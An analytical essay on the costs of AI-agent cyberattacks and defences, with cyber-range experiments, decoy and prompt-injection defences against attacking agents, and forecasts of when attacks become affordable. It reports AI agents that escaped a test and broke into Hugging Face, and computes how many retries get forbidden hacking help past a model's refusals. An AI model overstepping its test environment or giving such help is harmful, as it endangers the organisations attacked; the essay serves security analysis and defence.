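Testers could estimate how long defenders would have to respond by recording when an agent first sets off an alarm in the runs they already do. If the first alarm came 40 minutes into a 15.4-hour run, a team that saw it immediately would have about 14.7 hours to respond. If it came only when the agent copied the data, the team would have almost no time.

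Even that measurement would apply only if agents behaved the same way when defenders respond as when nobody does. An agent in a test without defenders has no reason to be quiet, so it may set off alarms that it would otherwise avoid. An agent that loses its foothold may give up or find another way in. Only tests with active defenders can show how much these changes in behavior affect the time available.

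## Can defenders make the later stages more expensive?

Defenders can't change the price of a token, but they can influence nearly everything else that determines the cost of an attack, including how many stages it has, how often each attempt succeeds and how much progress the attacker keeps after a failure.

### Four ways to raise the bill

Dividing a network into separate parts adds a stage to an attack. If the wholesaler puts the database server behind a firewall that accepts connections only from an administrator's machine, an agent on the clerk's laptop has to take over that machine before it can reach the server.

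Removing spare permissions and leftover credentials makes an agent search longer. Suppose it looks through 200 places that might hold a useful password. If there are k passwords in n places, it checks (n + 1)/(k + 1) places on average to find one. With nine passwords, that is about 20 places. If the wholesaler removes eight of them, it is about 100. At 40 cents per place, finding one then costs about $40 instead of $8. Removing the ninth helps far more, because the search then fails and the agent needs another method.

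Decoys, such as fake passwords and fake servers, make an agent do useless work. If half of an agent's actions go to decoys and it still has to do as much real work as before, the attacker's computing bill doubles.

When defenders find and remove an intruder, the attacker has to pay to repeat earlier stages. The four-stage attack on the wholesaler cost $170 if the attacker kept their progress after every failure and $286 if they had to start again each time. Real defenders notice only some failures, so the table includes cases in between. Its last column adds a fifth stage, before the data theft, that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds half the time.

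| Chance that a failed attempt gets the intruder removed | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $170 | $210 |
| One in five | $188 | $252 |
| One in two | $220 | $334 |
| Always | $286 | $542 |

The extra stage adds $40 to the attacker's cost if defenders never remove the attacker, but $256 if they do so after every failure, because the attacker then has to complete the earlier stages twice as many times. A criminal who attacks small firms might pay $3,000 for a success. To raise the cost above $3,000, the wholesaler would need 71 extra stages if it never removed the attacker, 13 if it did so after one failure in five, and four if it did so after every failure.

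Removing an intruder late costs the attacker more than removing one early. An intruder who has just gained a foothold has spent about $4, while one about to take the data has spent about $60. But waiting that long would be very risky for the wholesaler. Removal forces the attacker to start again only if the defenders close the way in and change the stolen passwords.

Attackers can reduce the risk of removal by working quietly, but this costs more. *StealthBench* (2026) covers 771 runs by eight models on hacking challenges. A success that a panel of judges also rated as stealthy cost 1.7 times as much as a success of any kind for GLM-5.2, and 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 still needed only 54 cents per stealthy success, so caution alone wouldn't make such simple attacks expensive.

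### Cyber ranges with AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that adding AI defenders to cyber ranges cut the attacker's success from 100% to between 0 and 55%. Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the defending models, or for CYBER RANGES, which sells training networks.

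In one set of tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour to attack a network of either six or thirty machines, and collected a hidden flag from each machine it captured. The table shows the results when another copy of Opus 4.6 defended the network.

| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines | Defender's computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 | – |
| One agent on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 | $10.39 and about $2 |
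| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 | $11 and $63 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 | 0 | $2.81 and $1.31 |

A new obstacle raises the cost of an attack only if the attacker has no cheaper way around it. Agents that guarded a single machine still lost 60% to 70% of the flags, a result the headline range leaves out. On the small network, the attacker went through an unguarded web server with the same flaw.

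The zeros are less impressive than they look because, on the larger network, the defending agents set every machine's firewall to refuse connections, which made all the servers unreachable. If the wholesaler protected its database this way, nobody could take orders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by some of the same researchers, covers competitions in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time. The defenders succeeded more often than the attackers, but the difference was not statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep their services running.

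Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two professional training networks. The defender knew the whole network, had administrators' passwords and started half an hour before the attacker. On a simulated company network, the attack took 4 hours 11 minutes and captured 11 machines when there was no defender. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took 12 hours 9 minutes and captured six, which is the source of the 55% figure. If the attack's cost per hour was constant, its total cost roughly tripled.

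The attacker still gained control of the company's accounts. The defender had changed the staff's passwords but not the factory password on the monitoring system, and that system had recorded the commands containing the new passwords. When Alias Robotics' smaller model defended, the attacker again captured 11 machines, in 4 hours 45 minutes. This defender noticed the attack after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, but later locked itself out of its own machine.

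On a simulated military network, the attacker captured nothing from either defender. Opus detected it after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The smaller model never detected it and put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, so in that run the network's existing strong passwords and login limits stopped the attack. Each defender faced each of these networks only once, and the attacking agent was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy.

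The undefended attacks show that ordinary maintenance could do a lot to protect a network. The agents got into eight machines through default accounts that nobody had changed and six through a shared administrator password, but only one through a software flaw. Changing those passwords would have used almost no tokens.

### From hidden instructions to decoy copies

Early defences against AI attackers tried to sabotage the attacker's model. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, a set of fake services with deliberate weaknesses. When an agent breaks into one, Mantis replies with hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. One version tries to make the agent compromise the attacker's own computer. A milder version, the tarpit, leads the agent through endless pointless steps and feeds it as much text as possible, which increases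 the attacker's token bill. Mantis worked more than 95% of the time against models of the day such as GPT-4o. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes a similar defence against automated scammers, which draws their agents into harmless but expensive tasks.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, found that most such tricks work without hidden instructions. They planted misleading text in files, logs and web pages to stop, delay or expose agents, and protected all 11 of their test machines. But they assumed nobody would step in when an agent got stuck, whereas a criminal watching the run could restart it.

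Newer models are harder to fool. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection, and some attacking agents skip machines that look like decoys. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of fixed decoy on six models. The decoys affected less than a fifth of the agents' steps on average.

Their own system uses a small model to invent new decoys while the agent explores. Across 60 pairings of an attacking model with a web application, the agents directed half of their actions at these decoys, and no agent exploited a real target in three tries. Keeping the agents away from the real target matters much more than wasting their actions. Doubling the cost of a typical attack on Zero Energy would only raise it from $168 to $336, which most criminals could still afford.

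Fixed decoys still work well as alarms. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had a model read each web application's source code, plant decoys and predict where an attacker would strike. When a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a predicted spot, a router sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application with fake secrets. Across 40 tasks, this cut successful attacks by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 to 5, and those by ARTEX from 20 to 0, though nine of ARTEX's defended runs were invalid or missing. On 20 new tasks, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to 0. Zero successes in 20 runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to 17%, but even at that rate each success would cost about 4.5 times as much as before.

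ARTEX often didn't detect its own failures. On 12 of the 20 new tasks, its attack worked only on the copy. Across 120 defended tasks, it reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times. An attacker therefore has to pay to check what the agent returns, or risk selling worthless data.

Planning the decoys cost only about $2 per application. However, Roh and colleagues didn't test whether blocking the same visitors would have worked as well. Their router could also always identify the attacker's requests, whereas a real attacker could return from a different address.

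*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared a decoy with an ordinary repair. When a mock service leaked a real key, a small open-weight model stole records in all 20 sessions. It failed in all 20 sessions with the leak closed and in all 20 with a fake key in place of the real one. The fake key therefore prevented no more thefts than closing the leak, but it identified the attacker and triggered a block in 19 sessions.

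In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a model ignored every decoy because a real key was within reach, so decoys need to be where an attacker has to look. A legitimate AI agent with a valid key also tried a fake one and lost its access, so touching a decoy isn't proof of an attack.

OpenAI also recommended decoys after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Tracebit, which sells decoys, says OpenAI reasoned that an agent slows down when it can't be sure a credential is safe to use.

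### The defender's own bill

An attacker pays for computing only while an attack lasts, but a defender has to keep watching all year. At $1.31 an hour, the agent that protected all thirty machines would cost about $11,500 a year. It would probably cost less in practice because much of the work is securing the machines at the start, although the agent would still have to investigate alarms throughout the year.

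*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested whether spending more helps as much with investigating attacks as with carrying them out. Models tried 39 capture-the-flag challenges and answered 31 questions about recorded intrusions by searching a fictional company's logs. The table shows how scores changed when the spending limit per task rose from $0.80 to $2.10.

| Model | Attack challenges solved | Investigation points earned |
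|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 73.0% to 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending doesn't improve investigation the way it improves attacks. Even with a limit of $4.20, DeepSeek's investigation score rose by less than one percentage point. They think a larger budget gives an attacking agent more chances to recover from false starts, while an investigating agent that has missed the crucial log entry often just runs more searches.

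The evidence for this is fairly weak. GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern, and Opus 4.8 had little room to improve its investigation score. The questions have also been public for years, and Opus earned half the points without seeing any logs, so it may have learned some of the answers in training. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) gives some support from a different test, where reasoning models gained less on defensive security questions than they had in mathematics and programming.

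Running Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents per question, but a defender also has to investigate false alarms. If one alert in 10,000 comes from a real attack, and each alert takes as much work as one of these questions, the defender pays $3,100 per real attack. That is about 18 times what a typical attack on Zero Energy costs. Well-placed decoys and other alarms that rarely go off by accident would reduce that bill more than cheaper tokens would.

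### Is security a contest of token spending?

The essay *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* claims that owners must outspend attackers. One reply is that an owner fixes each flaw once, while every attacker has to find one for themselves.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and a $100 search has a 10% chance of finding each one. The owner pays for some searches and fixes the flaws they find. An attacker then runs one search on each of many programs in the same condition.

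| Owner's spending | Flaws left on average | Attacker's cost per successful search |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | $114 |
| $1,000 | 7 | $197 |
| $2,000 | 2.4 | $461 |
| $4,000 | 0.3 | $3,431 |

The essay is right that the owner has to spend heavily, since it takes 40 searches, at a total cost of $4,000, to make the program this difficult to attack. But that spending raises the cost for every attacker, and if a thousand companies use the program, the defence costs only $4 per company.

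The reply depends on attackers working separately and everyone installing the fixes. But one attacker can find a flaw and sell it to the rest, and attackers can use a published fix to work out the flaw before users install it, as in the Firefox experiment. New code also brings new flaws, so the owner has to keep paying to find and fix them.

A defender has to pay the full cost of finding weaknesses inside its own network. The wholesaler's leftover passwords and excessive permissions are specific to it, so no other company shares the cost of finding them. Attackers can't reuse them against other companies either, so the two sides are more evenly matched than they are when searching for flaws in popular software.

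### Why attackers can automate more freely

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use autonomous AI in the way attackers can, even if they have the money. His first reason, as Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), is that an attacking agent gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. A defending agent gets no such signal, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an intruder nobody has noticed.

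Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may achieve nothing, but a defensive action takes place on systems that people are using, and a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows the defence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, such mistakes left servers unreachable, and one defender locked itself out.

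This disadvantage varies by task. Decoys can remove the attacker's clear signal, as when ARTEX mistook fake secrets for real ones. Some defensive actions are also easy to reverse, and the NCSC suggests judging each by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Wrongly blocking the clerk's laptop for 15 minutes would do little harm, so the wholesaler could reasonably let software do it without approval. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, a decoy's alert cut off an attacker about 0.3 seconds after the login attempt began, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests.

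Defenders can also have agents look for weaknesses in a copy of their systems, where mistakes do little harm. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search on a staging version of its research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, so the exercise mainly tested the later stages of an attack. They found a five-step route to other users' data, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens. AISI has since fixed the flaw, so attackers can no longer use that route, however much they spend.

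People's time probably cost far more. Three engineers working on it full-time at $100 an hour (an invented staffing level) would have cost $24,000. Having a model read the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, which made this the most labour-intensive method AISI tried. Agents that attacked the live copy gave more conclusive results because they could show that a route worked.

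The exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one detected their repeated attempts to get credentials and some unexpected network traffic. A company relying on the basic system would have had no warning of the same attack, however long it took.

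## How long will the advantage last?

The cost of computing protects a network only until someone who wants to attack it can afford to. Nobody knows precisely when that will be, so a calculation that readers can repeat with better numbers is more useful than a single date.

### A formula for the closing time

Let C be the expected cost per success today, B the most an attacker will pay (the amount called W in the first section) and d the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the attack costs C/dᵗ. The cost margin closes when this equals B, which happens after

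t = ln(C/B) / ln(d) years.

If an attack costs $10,000 and the attacker will pay up to $100, the attack becomes affordable in 2 years if its cost falls 10-fold a year, in 1.25 years if it falls 40-fold a year, and in 2.9 years if it falls 5-fold a year.

The formula counts only the cost of computing, but an attacker's other costs don't fall with the price of tokens. If each success also takes F dollars of labour and equipment, the attacker has only B − F left for tokens, so B − F replaces B in the formula. An attacker who will pay $100 in total and needs $80 of it for labour has $20 for tokens. If token prices fall 10-fold a year, the $10,000 attack then stays too expensive for 2.7 years instead of 2. If F is at least as large as B, cheaper tokens alone never make the attack worthwhile.

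Any date from this formula is an extrapolation that assumes the cost falls at a constant rate. In 2026, however, prices fell in jumps, and new models sometimes cut the cost overnight.

### Attacks that already cost less than $200

A typical attack on Zero Energy costs $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and a criminal who attacks small firms would pay up to $3,000. For attacks like this one, the cost of computing therefore no longer protects against such criminals if they can use the model without its safeguards.

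At 10-fold a year, the formula gives a closing time of −1.25 years, or the summer of 2025, before any publicly released model could carry out the attack. None could finish even The Last Ones, a much easier range, until April 2026. This criminal could afford the attack on Zero Energy as soon as a model could do it, so defenders gained no time from its price.

A hobbyist who will pay only $50 still can't afford an attack. That would remain true for about nine months if the cost falls 5-fold a year, or six months if it falls 10-fold. Using the estimated average cost of $220 instead of the median adds one or two months.

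Attacking a real company would probably cost more than attacking a cyber range with no security team. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the agency's security standards. The NCSC also warns against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

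Active defences would have to make the attack 18 times as expensive to restore the margin against the $3,000 criminal. Even if they made it 50 times as expensive, raising its cost to $8,400, the margin would last only five months if that cost fell 10-fold a year, or eight months if it fell 5-fold a year.

### An attack that costs $20,000

Suppose an intrusion costs $20,000 in tokens because the attacker has to find a new flaw first. Claude Mythos Preview's search for a flaw in OpenBSD cost slightly less. The table compares the $20,000 intrusion with the attack on Zero Energy for three of the attackers described earlier.

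| Cost today | Attacker will pay | Closes at 5-fold a year | At 10-fold | At 40-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $168 | $50 | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| $168 | $3,000 | Already closed | Already closed | Already closed |
| $20,000 | $50 | 45 months | 31 months | 19 months |
| $20,000 | $3,000 | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| $20,000 | $750,000 | Already closed | Already closed | Already closed |

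Cost is most useful as protection against the criminal who would pay $3,000, because the wholesaler could replace its old servers and remove most of its leftover passwords in 10 to 14 months.

The estimate of 10 to 14 months assumes that the attacker pays the whole $20,000 to break into one company. If the attacker can spread that cost over ten victims with the same flawed software, it falls to $2,000 each, and the margin is already gone. The estimate is realistic only if most of the $20,000 goes on work specific to one network.

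### An attack that no model has completed

The formula fails when no model can carry out the attack. In Irregular's tests on real systems, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the Elite challenges. With a success rate of zero, the expected cost per success is infinite, and the formula implies that the margin will never close, even though a later model may succeed.

The amount spent on failed attacks sets a minimum cost only for the models that failed, so it can't reliably show how long the advantage will last. The unsuccessful attempts to attack Chrome imply that a success with those models would cost at least about $33,000. If that cost fell 10-fold a year, it would take at least a year to reach $3,000, but a new model could succeed for much less.

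Zero Energy shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose testers had run GPT-5.6 Sol on the range twelve times in July 2026, at an invented cost of $400 per run, and every run had failed. By the rule of thumb for failures, a success would probably have cost at least $1,600. If that cost fell 10-fold a year, it would have taken almost seven months to reach $429. GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months after Sol, solved the range for $429.

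For an attack of this kind, the waiting time has two parts:

waiting time = K + the larger of 0 and ln(C₁/B) / ln(d),

where K is the time until some model can do it and C₁ is what the attack costs with that model. On Zero Energy, C₁ was $429, so an attacker who would pay $3,000 had to wait only for K. If a new kind of attack cost $30,000 at first, the same attacker would have to wait another year at 10-fold a year.

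K is much harder to forecast than the price. One method is to extrapolate time horizons. If an attack takes an expert eight times as long as the tasks that leading models can do reliably now, the horizon has to double three times. That would take 24 months if it doubles every eight months, or about 14 months if it doubles every 4.7 months.

This method works only if the attack is hard because it is long. An attack on a well-protected target may instead require an idea that no current model can produce. Irregular found that Astra more than doubled Sol's 17% success rate on Hard challenges, but that result doesn't show how close either model came to solving an Elite one.

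### When will open-weight models catch up?

Most attackers can't use a leading closed model with its safeguards switched off, so they may have to wait for an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking. The measured lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates when that will be.

According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, one that can solve Zero Energy should appear between early January and early April 2027. This is also an extrapolation, because AISI measured the lag on two open-weight models before Astra existed. AISI says the result doesn't predict whether later open-weight models will reproduce the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

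April is better supported than January, because Zero Energy is a long attack and the four-month figure comes from short tasks.

Two results from later in 2026 partly test the estimated lag of 4 to 7 months. Mythos Preview first completed the range The Last Ones in April, so the estimate implied that an open-weight model would do the same between August and November. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly completed it in one run out of ten, compared with three out of ten for Mythos Preview. If Moonshot published the weights at the end of July, as it had announced, this happened slightly earlier than the estimate implied. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Claude Mythos 5 on three newer ranges about five months after Mythos 5 came out, which is consistent with the estimate.

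KBY Technologies reports that, according to the NCSC, open models will "likely" gain comparable cyber abilities during 2027. That agrees with the estimate from the lag but allows for a date up to eight months later. The NCSC normally uses "likely" to mean a probability of about 55% to 75%, so it is far from certain that open models will have these abilities even by the end of 2027.

#### Reasons to expect a later date

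Open-weight models have tended to stall on long attacks, as GLM-5.2 did on The Last Ones. Zero Energy probably exposes this weakness more, because it has no planted route and the Astra models had to build some of their own tools. An open-weight model could match Astra on most hacking tasks and still fail there.

Tighter controls on AI chips could also slow the Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models. If the controls doubled the lag to between 8 and 14 months, the forecast would move to between May and November 2027. A developer might train a capable enough model but not publish its weights.

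#### Reasons to expect an earlier date

The midpoint of AISI's estimates of the lag has fallen from eight months in 2025 to five and a half. Closed models are still improving quickly, and their developers could release cheaper versions with similar abilities. An attacker who can misuse one of these wouldn't have to wait for an open-weight model. Johnson (2026) reports growing concern among researchers about cheaper, more efficient models in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*.

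Attackers could skip the wait by stealing access. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) reports that two companies, Railway and OpenCode, recently lost their users' API keys, which work like passwords for paid services.

A thief with such a key still has to get past the model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 12 tries to get help from Astra and between two and three to get it from Sol. But an intrusion takes hundreds of calls, and the model has to keep complying while OpenAI monitors the account.

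Stealing the model itself would be worse, because the thief could run it without monitoring. OpenAI says it has isolated its systems more strictly and encrypted saved copies of its models. If those protections failed, the thief would have Astra's abilities immediately, regardless of the usual lag.

### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Past forecasts give some idea of how much to trust these. In January 2024, the NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks were unlikely before 2025. That forecast seems to have been right, because the first reported espionage campaign run mostly by an AI agent came in 2025.

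The next assessment was less accurate. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. People still did 10% to 20% of the work in the campaign that Anthropic reported that November. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as an AI model completing a whole attack in the real world, including finding new flaws. Booz Allen is a consultancy that urges the American government to spend more on such systems, but Hugging Face's published timeline supports its main point.

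The NCSC's forecast was about attackers, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. Even so, the ability arrived sooner than the NCSC expected. The NCSC may still have judged the evidence well. On the British government's probability scale, "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, so roughly three in ten events rated unlikely should happen. The assessment also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

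AISI has underestimated the pace of progress more than once. Within three months, it lowered its estimated doubling time for cyber time horizons from eight months to 4.7, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI says its fitted curve is "not a future prediction", but anyone who had used it as one would have expected these models' abilities later than they arrived.

After the Zero Energy results, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," as Constantin reports. According to Thesis9, AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

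Forecasts of what models can do have tended to be too slow, but at least one well-known forecast of how fast they get cheaper was probably too fast. Epoch AI's earlier median estimate was a 50-fold fall in price a year, far above Denain's estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold. Correcting every forecast in the same direction would therefore be a mistake.

Zero Energy gives the only direct test of the formula on a long attack. From a starting cost of $429 with GPT-6 Astra, the formula predicts the following costs 75 days later, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

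| Annual fall in cost | Predicted cost | Actual median cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $308 | $168 |
| 10-fold | $267 | $168 |
| 40-fold | $201 | $168 |

The actual cost was lower than all three predictions. But the true fall could have been anywhere from about 1.2-fold to 5.5-fold, which is consistent with all three rates, so the test is good evidence only against very slow rates.

It's too early to judge the NCSC's newest projections. In June 2026, it assessed that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. By November, the NCSC was seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that exploited familiar weaknesses. This may be the start of what it projected for 2028, but it hasn't said how many attacks would count as large-scale.

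The NCSC went further in its annual review in November. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the agency thinks it "highly likely" (about 80% to 90%) that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure. It gives the same probability that China, Russia and other states will be using AI routinely in their cyber operations.

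The annual review also provides a baseline from just before GPT-6 Astra came out. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still used known flaws, stolen credentials or deception. If cheaper agents make many more attacks worthwhile, later counts should rise, although better detection or a change in reporting could also raise them.

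### Slow, middle and fast cases

The next table applies the formula to an attack that costs about $20,000 and a criminal who would pay about $3,000. The middle case assumes the cost falls 7-fold a year, roughly halfway between 5-fold and 10-fold on a logarithmic scale. The slow case uses 3-fold, the estimated gain from better algorithms alone, and the fast case uses 40-fold, Epoch AI's older estimate for GPT-4's level of performance. These two cases also change the starting cost and the criminal's limit by a factor of two in each direction.

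The last two rows are a separate forecast of when an open-weight model will solve Zero Energy. Its slow case uses the longest lag that AISI measured in 2025.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost today (C) | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Attacker will pay (B) | $1,500 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Annual fall in cost (d) | 3-fold | 7-fold | 40-fold |
| Cost margin closes after | 36 months | 12 months | Under 2 months |
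| Cost margin closes in | December 2029 | November 2027 | January 2027 |
| Open-weight lag | 10 months | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Open-weight model solves Zero Energy | July 2027 | February 2027 | January 2027 |

The slow and fast cases for cost are almost three years apart, but both are fairly unlikely because the middle-case values for all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. Changing one input at a time from the middle case shows how much each matters.

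| Input changed | Slow value | Fast value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost today | 16 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| What the attacker will pay | 16 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| Annual fall in cost | 21 months | 6 months | 15 months |

For a given attack and kind of attacker, the length of the advantage depends most on how fast the attack's cost falls. A slower fall changes the wait more than a faster one. In the middle case, the cost falls 7-fold a year; a 3-fold fall would add nine months to the wait, and a 40-fold fall would remove less than six. The rate also matters more when an attack is further from being affordable, because a slower rate lengthens every wait by the same proportion. By comparison, doubling the attack's cost adds about four months at 7-fold a year, whether the attack costs $20,000 or $2 million.

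Changing the kind of attacker has a much larger effect than any of these. In the middle case, the $20,000 attack stays too expensive for a hobbyist for about three years, while the gang that attacks large firms can afford it today. The wholesaler and the manufacturer could therefore get very different answers from the same formula and prices, because they attract different attackers.
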